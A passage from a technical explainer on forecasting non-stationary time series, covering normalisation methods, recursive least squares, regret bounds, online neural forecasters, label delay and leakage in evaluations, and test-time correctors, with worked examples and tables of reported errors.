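Researchers call this loss *over-stationarisation*. According to Berthelier and colleagues, *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) described the problem and fed the removed statistics back into the model's attention layers, which set how much weight each part of the input receives. Dish-TS (2023) learns separate statistics for the input and the output, because the forecast period may have a different mean from the input window. SAN (2023) divides the window into slices, normalises each one, and predicts the mean and standard deviation of future slices from those of past ones. Berthelier and colleagues object that these remedies either work with only one type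 of model or need complicated training.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* compared several of them on the same model, a transformer called Crossformer that has no normalisation of its own. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over four horizons:

| Method | Influenza-like illness | Exchange rates | Transformer temperature 1 | Transformer temperature 2 |
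|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instance normalisation | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| Non-stationary Transformer | 0.781 | 0.484 | 0.086 | 0.203 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |

Plain RevIN achieves most of the improvement. Its successors reduce the error further by at most 13%, and sometimes increase it slightly. Dish-TS was too unstable on single target series to include in the comparison. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that all these methods subtract one number and divide by another, so a lopsided distribution stays lopsided. It replaces this step with a non-linear transformation that the forecaster can still reverse.

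### Statistics from a short window

A short window gives poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation. With independent noise, the average of three of the shop's months has a standard error of 5.8 units, and this error passes into the forecast unless the network learns to correct for it. The estimate of the standard deviation is worse, typically off by about half the true value with three observations and a fifth with twelve. Correlated noise has the same effect as shortening the window further.

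Evidence from real data is indirect. When Bishi and colleagues shortened the input from 128 hours to 24, the weekend error rose from 26.14 to 29.76 for Chronos-2 and from 23.82 to 33.15 for TimesFM. Both models' weekday errors more than doubled. Noisier statistics may have contributed, but a 24-hour input also contains at most one example of the daily pattern. With 48 hours, the weekend errors changed by only about 3%.

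A window with little or no variation causes a more extreme failure, because dividing by a standard deviation close to zero produces enormous values. Berthelier and colleagues found such windows where missing readings had become runs of zeros, and removed them before training. Outliers also distort the mean and standard deviation. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) tests a version of RevIN that instead uses the median and the median absolute deviation, which a single extreme value hardly moves. This protects against outliers but does not help with short windows, because the median is a noisier estimate of the centre than the mean when the noise is normally distributed.

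### When the rule itself changes

Instance normalisation treats each window separately, so it cannot correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If hot days start to reduce the kiosk's sales because customers leave for the beach, the normalised temperatures look the same as before, and the old rule wrongly predicts higher sales. Liang, Chen and colleagues, in *DeepBooTS* (2026), observe that most forecasting methods remain vulnerable to concept drift despite widely using instance normalisation. They build a network in which each block corrects the errors of the previous ones, and report an average improvement of 15.8% over existing methods.

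Berthelier and colleagues tested a narrower fix, adding separate constants to the restoring step so that the model could learn a fixed difference between the statistics of the window and those of the forecast period. On artificial series with such a difference, setting the constants well reduced the error by 15%. The method failed on real data because the difference kept changing.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* proposes ShifTS, which treats shifts in level and scale before concept drift. The method is based on the idea that a rule can seem to change because the model lacks part of the relevant input. Suppose the kiosk's manager forecasts next week's sales from last week's temperatures. A warm week tends to be followed by a warmer one in spring and a cooler one in autumn, so the relationship between last week's temperature and next week's sales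 changes with the season. Next week's sales have a stable relationship with next week's temperature, but that temperature is unknown.

ShifTS therefore predicts only the most useful parts of the external variables:

1. RevIN normalises the target series and the external variables.
2. In training, where the future is on record, the method joins each variable's past and future values and cuts them into overlapping slices as long as the forecast horizon. It learns a weight for each slice, sets below-average weights to zero, and adds up the weighted slices. The authors call this sum the *surrogate feature* and expect the surviving slices to be those with a consistent relation to the target.
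3. The forecasting model learns to predict both the target and the surrogate feature from past values alone.
4. A small network turns the predicted surrogate feature into an adjustment, which the method adds to the forecast of the target. RevIN then restores the level and scale.

With ShifTS, Crossformer's errors on the four series in the last table were 0.668, 0.470, 0.076 and 0.194. These are 43% to 82% lower than without instance normalisation, and 18%, 1%, 11% and 5% lower than with RevIN alone. The comparison with RevIN is a fairer measure of the part of ShifTS that addresses concept drift. For iTransformer, a newer model that already normalises its inputs, ShifTS reduced the error by 14% on influenza-like illness, 15% on exchange rates and about 5% on the transformer temperatures. The gains were larger where the external variables carried more information about the target in the same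 period. On exchange rates, SAN alone did better than ShifTS, and ShifTS with SAN in place of RevIN did slightly better than either, with an error of 0.407.

The order of normalisation and concept-drift correction matters. Without normalisation, four general methods for concept drift, which search for rules that hold across all parts of the training data, reduced Crossformer's influenza error only to between 2.0 and 2.3. RevIN alone reduced it to 0.815, and adding two of these methods to RevIN changed the error little.

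The comparison omits popular traffic, electricity and weather datasets because their distributions are nearly stationary, so it covers the cases where normalisation should help most. The method also has no theoretical guarantee. The model learns its weights from the training data and stays fixed afterwards. It can find a relationship that held throughout the training period, but if the café closes after training, no slice of the training data contains the new relationship.

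## Retraining and incremental updating

A model trained before the café near the kiosk closed needs new parameters to capture the new rule. *Refitting* estimates the parameters from scratch on a chosen stretch of past data. A *warm start* continues training from the old values, usually on recent data only. *Recursive updating* adjusts the parameters after each observation, and the forecaster can then delete that observation.

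For an average, updating and refitting give the same result. If the shop's last twelve months average 120 and the next month brings 133, moving the average by a thirteenth of the difference gives 121, the same as averaging all thirteen months. Least squares also has a single best set of parameters, so a recursive update can reproduce a refit exactly. A neural network has many sets of parameters that fit the past about equally well, and which set training reaches depends on the starting point and the order of the data. A refit and a warm start can therefore give different forecasts from the same record.

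### Recursive least squares

*Recursive least squares* updates a regression after each observation, with exponential discounting of the past. Let $x_t$ hold the inputs, $\theta$ the weights and $\lambda$ the forgetting factor. The method also stores a matrix $P$, called the covariance, which measures how uncertain the weights are. Each observation triggers three calculations:

$$K_t = \frac{P_{t-1}x_t}{\lambda + x_t'P_{t-1}x_t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - x_t'\theta_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(P_{t-1} - K_t x_t'P_{t-1}\big).$$

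The *gain* $K_t$ sets how far the weights move for each unit of forecast error, and it is large when the weights are uncertain. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, restate the standard result that at every step these weights minimise the discounted sum of squared errors plus a penalty for moving away from the starting guess. The penalty fades as data arrive.

Suppose the kiosk always sells 20 ice creams plus $\theta$ more per degree, and the manager wants to track $\theta$. The current estimate is 4, with $P = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. On a 20-degree day the forecast is 100, but the kiosk sells 126.

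1. The gain is $0.001 \times 20/(0.9 + 20 \times 0.001 \times 20) = 0.02/1.3$, or about 0.0154.
2. The error of 26 moves the weight by $0.0154 \times 26 = 0.4$, to 4.4.
3. The covariance falls to $(0.001 - 0.0154 \times 20 \times 0.001)/0.9$, or about 0.00077.

The inverse of $P$ gives a quick check because it follows a simpler update, $P_t^{-1} = \lambda P_{t-1}^{-1} + x_t^2$. Here that is $0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 400 = 1{,}300$, and $1/1{,}300$ is again 0.00077. Without forgetting ($\lambda = 1$), the inverse would keep growing, so the gain would shrink towards zero and the method would eventually stop responding to changes in the rule.

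### Wind-up

Forgetting causes the opposite problem when the inputs carry no information. A day at 0 degrees provides no information about sales per degree, so the weight stays the same, but $P$ still grows by a factor of $1/0.9$. After 30 such days it has grown 24-fold, and after 60 days more than 550-fold. Engineers call this growth *wind-up*. Before the cold spell, a chance error of 10 ice creams on a 10-degree day would have moved the estimate by 0.08. After 30 days at 0 degrees, the same error moves it by 0.67, which changes the forecast for a 25-degree day by 17 ice creams.

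Some growth in $P$ is reasonable, since the rule may have changed during the cold spell, but nothing limits it. Lai and Bernstein give a limit that holds under *persistent excitation*, the condition that the inputs keep varying in every direction. With one input whose square is at least $\alpha$ every day, $P$ never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $(1-\lambda)/\alpha$. With several inputs, the condition can fail even if no input is constant. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the data give information only about the sum of their weights, and the uncertainty about the difference grows without limit. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) also warns that stability is hard to guarantee without this condition.

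The usual fix is to cap $P$. With a cap of 0.005, the first mild day would move the kiosk's estimate by 0.36 instead of 0.67. Some variants reset $P$ periodically or vary the forgetting factor. Lai and Bernstein's method forgets only in directions where the current input provides information, so 30 days at 0 degrees would leave $P$ unchanged. They prove that $P$ stays within upper and lower limits even without persistent excitation. However, their stability results cover fixed parameters and noiseless data, where there is no reason to forget.

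### The step size as a hidden window

Storing $P$ is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. *Gradient updating* replaces it with a single number, the step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(\theta_{t-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ is the direction in which the latest loss rises fastest. With half the squared error as the loss, the update for the shop's level $m$ is $m + \eta(y_t - m)$. This is exponential discounting with $\lambda = 1 - \eta$, so choosing a step size also chooses a window. A step size of 0.1 gives a memory of ten months, and 0.01 gives a memory of 100.

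In a regression, the hidden window also depends on the inputs. With $\eta = 0.001$, an update on a 10-degree day closes 10% of the gap between the kiosk's estimated slope and the slope that would fit that day, and an update on a 20-degree day closes 40%. If the manager recorded the same days in Fahrenheit, as 50 and 68 degrees, each update would overshoot by more than the original gap and the estimates would diverge. Recursive least squares avoids this because $P$ rescales each step. In a neural network, the loss is steeper in some directions than in others, so with a single step size, different parts of the model forget old data at different rates.

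### What dynamic regret promises

The theory of online learning measures an updating method by its *dynamic regret*, the total by which its expected losses exceed those of the best parameters at each step:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f_t(\theta_t)\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_\theta f_t(\theta), \qquad V = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_\theta \lvert f_t(\theta) - f_{t-1}(\theta)\rvert .$$

Here $f_t$ is the expected loss at step $t$, and $V$ is the total change in the losses over $T$ steps. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, proved that gradient updating can keep the regret to order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the losses are convex, which means that they have no separate local minima. The argument resembles the earlier calculation of the best window for gradual drift:

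1. Restart the gradient method every $k$ steps. Within one stretch, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by an amount of order $\sqrt{k}$. There are $T/k$ stretches, so this adds up to $T/\sqrt{k}$.
2. The best fixed parameters also fall behind the moving optimum. Over all the stretches, this adds at most $2kV$.
3. The two amounts balance when $k$ is of order $(T/V)^{2/3}$, and their sum is then of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

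A constant step size proportional to $(V/T)^{1/3}$ achieves the same rate without restarts, with average regret per step of order $(V/T)^{1/3}$. Besbes and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The earlier results for bounded change have the same cube-root rate.

The guarantee covers total regret, not individual forecasts, so the method can still do badly right after a jump. It is also relative to the best parameters of the chosen model, which may be a poor model. If the losses keep changing at a steady rate, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$ and, as Besbes and colleagues prove, no method can make the average regret vanish.

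For a short series, the guarantee gives almost no information. Suppose the shop's manager considers forecasts between 100 and 120 and rescales the squared distance from the true level to lie between 0 and 1. The single jump then gives $V = 1$, and with $T = 40$ the bound is 11.7 times an unspecified constant. The total can't exceed 40 anyway, so the bound is uninformative if the constant is above 3.4. The recommended restarts would come in months 13, 25 and 37, although the level jumped in month 29.

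The manager would also have to know $V$ in advance. For one version of the problem, Besbes and colleagues calculate that tuning for a constant $V$ when it actually grows like $T^{1/4}$ raises the guaranteed regret from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{11/12}$. At 10,000 steps, that is 4,600 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) removes the need to know $V$, even if the learner sees only noisy losses and no gradients, but its bound grows with the square of the number of parameters. These results don't cover neural networks because their losses aren't convex. For such losses, *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) uses a weaker target based on stationarity in the optimisation sense, meaning a point where the loss is locally flat, which need not be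 its minimum.

Fixed schedules also lose accuracy when the rate of change varies. *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences* (Baby and Wang, 2019) studies how to forecast a mean that is observed with noise and whose total movement stays below a fixed limit. Moving averages and gradient descent with regular restarts have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, because they weight past observations the same way regardless of the data. Baby and Wang's method averages all data since its last restart, restarts only when those data show enough movement, and has regret of order $T^{1/3}$. For 1,000 steps, the two rates are about 32 and 10, ignoring constants.

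This advantage also needs a long record. To filter out noise, the proof uses a threshold of at least $\sigma\sqrt{24\ln T}$, which is 9.4 noise standard deviations for 40 months. The shop's jump contributes at most 5.8 to any quantity the method compares with this threshold, so the method would almost certainly never restart.

### What goes wrong in neural networks

A network that learns from each new observation can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. All of a network's forecasts share the same parameters, so an update that corrects winter forecasts also changes summer ones. Similarly, in the kiosk model, which has a single weight, one surprising 20-degree day raised the forecast for a 30-degree day by 12 ice creams, although no 30-degree day had occurred. Exponential discounting also forgets, but at a rate the forecaster chooses. In a network,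 the loss depends on which parameters the recent data happen to change.

The standard remedy is *replay*, in which the forecaster keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes some into every update. Outdated examples, however, bring back the bias that updating should remove. If every update of the shop's level combined one new month with one from before the jump, the estimate would settle at 110, halfway between the two levels. A small buffer also loses its oldest regimes as new examples replace old ones, and privacy rules may forbid storing the data at all.

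*Loss of plasticity* is a different failure, in which a network trained for a long time on changing data becomes slower to learn. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs $\max(0, a + bx)$. If an update makes $a + bx$ negative for every input that occurs, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so later updates can't make it active again. Another cause is weight growth, because a step of a given size changes the network's output relatively little when the weights are large. A warm start inherits both problems, but refitting from scratch removes them if there is enough data to train the whole network.

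### From FSNet to a pool of forecasters

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces FSNet, a network designed to adapt quickly and still retain recurring patterns. Its main network learns slowly, while a small adapter on each layer uses a smoothed record of that layer's recent gradients to rescale the layer's weights and outputs. When the short-run and long-run gradients point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a sudden change, the adapter searches a memory of 32 past adjustments and reuses the two most similar ones. Because the memory stores adjustments, FSNet doesn't need to keep the old data.

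A year later, *OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) updated the mix of models as well as their parameters. It combines one forecaster that treats each series separately with another that also uses the relations between series. The usual way to weight models is to multiply each one's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ after every step, and the paper uses a simple example to show that this can adapt slowly. One model has a loss of 0 for 50 steps and then 1 for 50 steps, and the other does the reverse. With $\eta = 0.01$, the better model's weight has only reached 0.62 after 50 steps. With $\eta = 1$, it is almost 1 within a few steps, but after the switch the weights take another 50 steps to become equal again. OneNet therefore adds a second set of weights, meant to react faster. A small network computes them from the latest outcome and each model's latest forecast multiplied by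 that model's long-run weight.

Zhang and colleagues report mean squared errors 53% lower on average than those of the best earlier methods on four datasets. Part of this gain comes from the choice of forecaster. In forecasts of electricity use by 321 customers, a transformer that treated each series separately and used ordinary online updates had an error of 5.0, compared with 7.0 for FSNet and 2.2 for OneNet.

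Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, argue that a single set of weights cannot preserve knowledge of a regime during its absence. Their method, CEP, keeps several forecasters and trains each on one regime:

1. For each new input, compute the mean and standard deviation of its recent values.
2. Find the forecaster whose stored mean and standard deviation are closest.
3. If the input's mean is more than three stored standard deviations away, copy that forecaster and use the copy for the new regime.
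4. When the outcome arrives, update only the forecaster that made the forecast. Skip the update if the outcome itself appears to belong to another regime.
5. Delete forecasters that have been idle for too long.

The CEP experiments used one series from each of eight public datasets. Each network was initially trained on the first quarter of a series, then forecast the rest online, 30 or 60 steps ahead. Adding CEP to seven types of network reduced the error in 47 of 56 cases, by 3.5% on average. It made no difference on road traffic, where it added no forecasters, and slightly increased the error in two cases on weather data. When the networks forecast only one step ahead, CEP changed almost nothing.

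The table compares CEP with earlier online methods, all built on the same convolutional network. It gives mean squared errors for four of the eight datasets. ER and DER++ are replay methods.

| Method | Exchange rates | Electricity use | Electrical transformer load | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.542 | 0.344 | 0.463 | 0.691 |
| ER | 2.909 | 0.624 | 0.454 | 1.110 |
| DER++ | 2.515 | 0.580 | 0.407 | 1.076 |
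| FSNet | 3.486 | 0.843 | 0.470 | 1.466 |
| OneNet | 1.130 | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.673 |
| CEP | 0.412 | 0.309 | 0.459 | 0.691 |

FSNet did worse than the single network on all eight datasets, and the replay methods did worse on most. Zhan and colleagues attribute this largely to models receiving outcomes only after the whole forecast period, whereas earlier tests had let them see part of the next outcome in advance. CEP had the lowest error on five of the eight datasets. But on exchange rates, a different network, SegRNN, had an error of 0.295 without CEP, so changing the network helped more than adding CEP did.

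Average error rose by 10.8% when the method could not create new forecasters, but by only 0.4% when it never deleted idle ones. The benefit therefore comes from separating the regimes, and deletion mainly saves memory.

CEP identifies a regime only by the level and spread of the inputs. If a cold spell cancels the effect of the café's closure, the kiosk's average sales are still 80 and CEP detects no new regime. CEP would probably also miss the shop's jump, because three stored standard deviations come to slightly more than 20 units with the default settings. It would then keep updating a single forecaster.

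Zhan and colleagues also sketch a proof that CEP's regret grows only like $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ recurring regimes, assuming that CEP almost always picks the right forecaster. But if switches are unpredictable, the first forecast after each one comes from the wrong forecaster, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ when switches occur at a constant rate. CEP can still save the time needed to relearn an old regime.

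If a rule drifts along a steady path, a method can predict the next period's parameters from those of earlier periods, whereas returning to an old model doesn't help. *Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (2025) makes this prediction using a compressed code, because most parameters hardly change, and then makes a further adjustment for each input. If the kiosk's sales per degree were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 in three successive summers, such a method could forecast with 4.3. Extrapolation magnifies estimation errors, so it needs many past periods to distinguish a trend from noise.

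### How often to retrain

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how much accuracy *global models*, which are fitted jointly to many series, lose when they are retrained less often. The study used five standard machine-learning models, such as linear regression and boosted trees, and five neural networks. The data were daily Walmart sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations from the M5 competition and weekly sales of 15,053 online vendors' products from the VN1 competition. Two slow models ran only on VN1. Zanotti refitted the models at ten intervals, from every week to never, and scored the forecasts over a full year.

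Even with no retraining, the error of point forecasts stayed within 5% of the weekly-retraining baseline for every model except CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. On VN1, retraining less often improved accuracy for many models. Probabilistic forecasts lost more accuracy, up to 5 or 6%, and on M5 the loss was statistically significant for longer retraining intervals. Zanotti suggests monthly retraining when probabilistic forecasts matter.

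Refitting monthly often cut computing time by about 75%, and never refitting cut it by about 90%, though the neural networks on M5 saved only about half. For a retailer of roughly Walmart's size, at an assumed \$3.50 per hour of computing, never retraining instead of retraining weekly lowered the estimated cost from about \$750,000 to almost \$250,000 for daily data, and from \$250,000 to \$15,000 for weekly data.

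A second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition and measured how much successive forecasts for the same date differ. Forecasts were as stable or more stable when models were retrained less often. Companies value stability because revised forecasts disrupt their plans, but stable forecasts can still be inaccurate. If the shop's manager had kept forecasting 100 after the jump, the forecasts would have been stable but 20 units too low.

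Neither study shows that a model of a single series can go without updates after a break. Zanotti assumes that the process generating the data is stable, and attributes the result to steady demand in both datasets. The models that were not retrained also still received recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow a jump in one product's sales without a change in parameters.

The test design also limited what retraining could achieve. Each refit used the entire past, at least 730 days per series for M5, so another week added less than 1% to the data. Frequent refits therefore barely change the parameters, and the comparison can't show how much a shorter window or a forgetting factor would have helped. Pooling the series dilutes local changes further, since each series supplies only about 0.004% of the M5 training data. A rule that changed for a single shop would hardly affect the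 fit, however often the company retrained.

For the shop's series, a model with its mean frozen at 100 has an expected squared error of 500 after the jump, compared with 108.3 for the average of the latest twelve months.

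## Updating a model when outcomes arrive late

Every updating method uses the errors of earlier forecasts. The shop's manager can measure the error of a one-month-ahead forecast after a month, but a forecast of the next twelve months takes a year to check. The time between issuing a forecast and being able to use its outcome is the *label delay* ("label" is the machine-learning term for an outcome). Sales jumped in month 29, so the earliest twelve-month forecast whose outcomes all come from the new market is the one made in month 28. Its last outcome arrived in month 40, so the manager has only one complete example of the new market.

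### A 24-hour forecast

Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts demand for each of the next 24 hours and makes a new forecast every hour. The forecast made at hour 100 covers hours 101 to 124, so an update that uses all 24 outcomes has to wait until hour 124. At hour 101, the supplier knows only the first of these outcomes, and the latest forecast whose outcomes are all known is the one made at hour 77.

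A researcher who replays old data has all the outcomes on file and can easily update the model too early, an error called *information leakage*. If the update at hour 101 uses the full outcome of the forecast made at hour 100, 23 of its 24 values are still in the future. The next forecast covers hours 102 to 125, so the model has trained on 23 of the 24 values it has to forecast. If demand jumps at hour 110, the model starts adjusting at hour 87.

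Suppose a frozen model's errors have a correlation of 0.98 from one hour to the next, and the supplier corrects the intercept by adding the latest usable error, which is $d$ hours old. The variance of the corrected error is $2(1-0.98^d)$ times that of the frozen model. The best linear correction adds only the fraction $0.98^d$ of the old error, which reduces the factor to $1-0.98^{2d}$.

| Age of the latest usable error | Variance after adding all of it | Best fraction to add | Variance after adding that fraction |
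|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (leaky) | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 24 hours | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 48 hours | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 96 hours | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

In the leaky test, the correction appears to remove 96% of the error variance, but it really removes 23%. If meter readings take another day to process, the same correction makes the forecasts worse. Adjustments should therefore be smaller when the delay is longer.

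### How leakage entered the tests

Pham and colleagues, who introduced FSNet, took their test procedure from online learning theory. In each round, the model makes a forecast and receives the true outcome before the next round starts. This is correct for forecasts one step ahead, but when the model forecasts 24 steps ahead, the full outcome takes 24 steps to arrive and the rounds are still one step apart. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025) reports that the published code of both FSNet and OneNet updated on the full outcome one step after each forecast.

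Several groups corrected a leak in the test procedure. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, point out that the old tests scored models on time steps already used to train them, and that only one step of each forecast was in the future. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, found that without the leak, online updates could do worse than no updates. They therefore update the model at once on a mixture of real and substitute outcomes. For a forecast of hours 101 to 124, the model trains at hour 101 on the real outcome for that hour and on the newest forecast for hours 102 to 124. This assumes that newer forecasts are better than older ones. A second process trains on complete outcomes as they arrive.

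Zhao and Shen measured the effect of the leak by training FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST with and without it on five datasets. Removing the leak raised the mean squared error by 107% on average, and the gap tended to grow with the horizon. OneNet had the lowest errors with the leak. Without it, OneNet's error when forecasting 24 steps ahead on ETTm1, a set of readings from an electrical transformer, rose from 0.173 to 1.335, and it became the worst of the three models on two datasets.

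### Correcting a frozen model

Test-time adaptation often leaves the trained model frozen and updates only a small corrector attached to it. The simplest corrector turns the frozen forecast $\hat y$ into $a + b\hat y$, with a shift $a$ and a scale $b$. It starts at $a=0$ and $b=1$, which leaves the forecast unchanged, and the forecaster adjusts both parameters after each new outcome to reduce the error. Fitting so few parameters takes fewer outcomes than fitting a whole network. The frozen network also keeps what it learned in training, and the forecaster can switch the corrector off.

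Four recent methods train larger correctors by gradient steps. TAFAS places small modules before and after the frozen model, with learned gates that control how strongly they act. PETSA keeps this design but uses fewer parameters and a different loss. COSA corrects only the output, using a short record of recent context. DynaTTA corrects the input and varies the strength of its updates with the measured shift in the latest data. All four can also learn from a forecast before all its outcomes are known. For example, at hour 110, ten outcomes of the forecast made at hour 100 are known, and using them does not leak future data.

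### Estimating the drift during the delay

A corrector that learns only from complete outcomes adapts to conditions that are at least one horizon old. Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, tries to estimate what has changed since then. For a horizon of $H$ steps, it does the following at each step $t$:

1. Update the forecasting model with one gradient step on the latest complete example, the forecast made at step $t-H$ and its outcome.
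2. Summarise that example as a list of numbers with one small network, and the current input with another. The difference between the two lists is the estimated drift.
3. Feed the difference into a third network, which produces two sets of coefficients for each layer of the forecasting model. Multiply the weight that links input $i$ to output $j$ by $\alpha_i\beta_j$.
4. Make the forecast, then undo the multiplication before the next step.

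The three small networks learn from historical data in random order, so that each pair of examples acts as an artificial drift. Zhao and Shen reason that a new level of demand may never have occurred before, but a rise of similar size may have. Their plots support this, since a much larger share of the test period's conditions lay outside the training data than of the changes between conditions. The small networks stay fixed after training, so Proceed can't learn a new kind of drift during deployment. It also can't detect a change that has not yet affected the inputs.

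Proceed reduced the average error by 42% for a convolutional network, 10% for PatchTST and 13% for iTransformer, compared with models that never updated. Most of the convolutional network's gain came from ordinary updating. Its error in forecasting electricity use 24 steps ahead was 57.8 without updates, 6.3 with delayed gradient steps and 5.9 with Proceed. Removing the drift estimate but keeping the gradient steps raised the average error by 4.9% for PatchTST and 7.3% for iTransformer.

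### An audit with honest timing

*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, October 2026) tested TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA under the rule that a corrector may use the outcome of a forecast made at step $s$ only from step $s+d$, where $d$ is at least the horizon $H$. Forecasts covered 24 steps, and the delays were 24, 48 and 96 steps. The two longer delays represent slow data processing. The forecasting model always received fresh inputs, and only the outcomes used for updates were late.

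The five datasets were ETTm1 and ETTh2 (electrical transformer readings taken every 15 minutes and every hour, respectively), weather measurements, electricity use by 321 customers, and road traffic at 862 sensors. Fentazi and colleagues enforced the rule inside the methods' published code and let the methods keep using partial outcomes. They trained PatchTST on the first quarter of each record, following the methods' own training procedure, and tested on the last 70%. They judged whether differences were significant by resampling two-day blocks of consecutive steps.

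They added persistence and seasonal-naive forecasts as baselines, along with two *closed-form* correctors, which compute their weights by recursive least squares instead of gradient steps. The first is a bank of filters. For every variable and every step of the horizon, each filter combines four inputs:

- the frozen forecast
- a constant
- the last observation minus the average of the past day
- the seasonal-naive forecast minus the same average

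Subtracting the average makes the inputs less correlated, which reduces the risk of wind-up, and capping the covariance reduces it further. A bank of six filters runs side by side, with forgetting factors from 0.99 to 1, so their memories range from 100 steps to the whole past. Each filter starts by copying the frozen forecast. The bank's forecast is the median of the six filters' forecasts and the frozen one.

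The second corrector is based on ELF, a method from *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025). ELF fits a linear forecaster alongside a frozen foundation model and combines their forecasts, which improved performance in all the paper's experiments. In Fentazi and colleagues' version, the linear forecaster takes the last 96 values as inputs and learns from all usable outcomes without discounting older ones. Each of the two forecasts gets more weight when its recent squared error is lower.

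The table gives mean squared errors at the shortest honest delay, 24 steps:

| Forecast | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
| Seasonal-naive | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
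| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |
| Filter bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

All four published methods reduced the error on ETTm1, although PETSA's gain was only about 1.5% and was significant for one of three trained copies of the model. DynaTTA beat the filter bank by 7%, but the two tied at longer delays, and DynaTTA needed about 2,500 times as much computing time per update. The ELF-style corrector beat all four methods at every delay.

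The baselines suggest that ETTm1 was different because the network was missing simple information about the daily pattern, which a corrector could supply. On ETTm1, the frozen network and three of the four methods had larger errors than the seasonal-naive forecast. The linear forecaster inside the ELF-style corrector, which ignores the network, had an error of 0.515, lower than any in the table. In a separate test with another trained PatchTST, a filter that could only shift and scale the forecast left the error almost unchanged, at 1.127 against 1.138. Adding the last observation and the seasonal-naive value reduced it to 0.651.

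On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain by any published method over the frozen model was TAFAS's 0.5% on traffic, which became a significant loss at longer delays. At the shortest delay, at least one method was significantly worse than the frozen model on each dataset. PETSA was worse on all four, by 5% on ETTh2, 20% on weather, 39% on electricity and 11% on traffic. All four methods were worse on electricity.

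### Leaky updates and training recipes

Fentazi and colleagues also measured the effect of the old leaky timing on simple correctors, rather than on the four published methods. One corrector adds a running average of recent errors to the forecast. On ETTh2, its error was 0.63 with leaky updates and 1.32 without leakage, an increase of 110%. The persistence baseline's error was 1.12, so the corrector beat it only with leaky updates. The filter bank, with its longer memories, was less sensitive on ETTm1, where its error rose by 7% to 8%.

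How they trained the frozen network mattered even more. On electricity use, PatchTST's error was 119.6 under their own training recipe, 25 times the 4.76 it had under the recipe that came with the published methods. Their recipe's error was 5 times as high on ETTh2, but it was lower on ETTm1. A weak starting model also makes adaptation look more effective. The filter bank cut the poorly trained network's error on electricity use from 119.6 to 5.7, which is still worse than the well-trained network's 4.76 with or without the bank.

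### Choosing a filter by its recent loss

The best forgetting factor varied with the dataset, the model and the delay. An obvious way to choose is to use the filter with the lowest total loss on the outcomes that have arrived so far, a rule called *follow the leader*. The table compares it with the median, using a simple linear model as the frozen forecaster and a delay of 24 steps:

| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
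|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter, chosen in hindsight | 1.167 | 0.559 | 0.650 | 5.660 | 0.592 |
| Follow the leader | 2.750 | 0.708 | 10.519 | 5.461 | 0.628 |
| Median of the bank | 1.172 | 0.557 | 0.805 | 6.036 | 0.596 |

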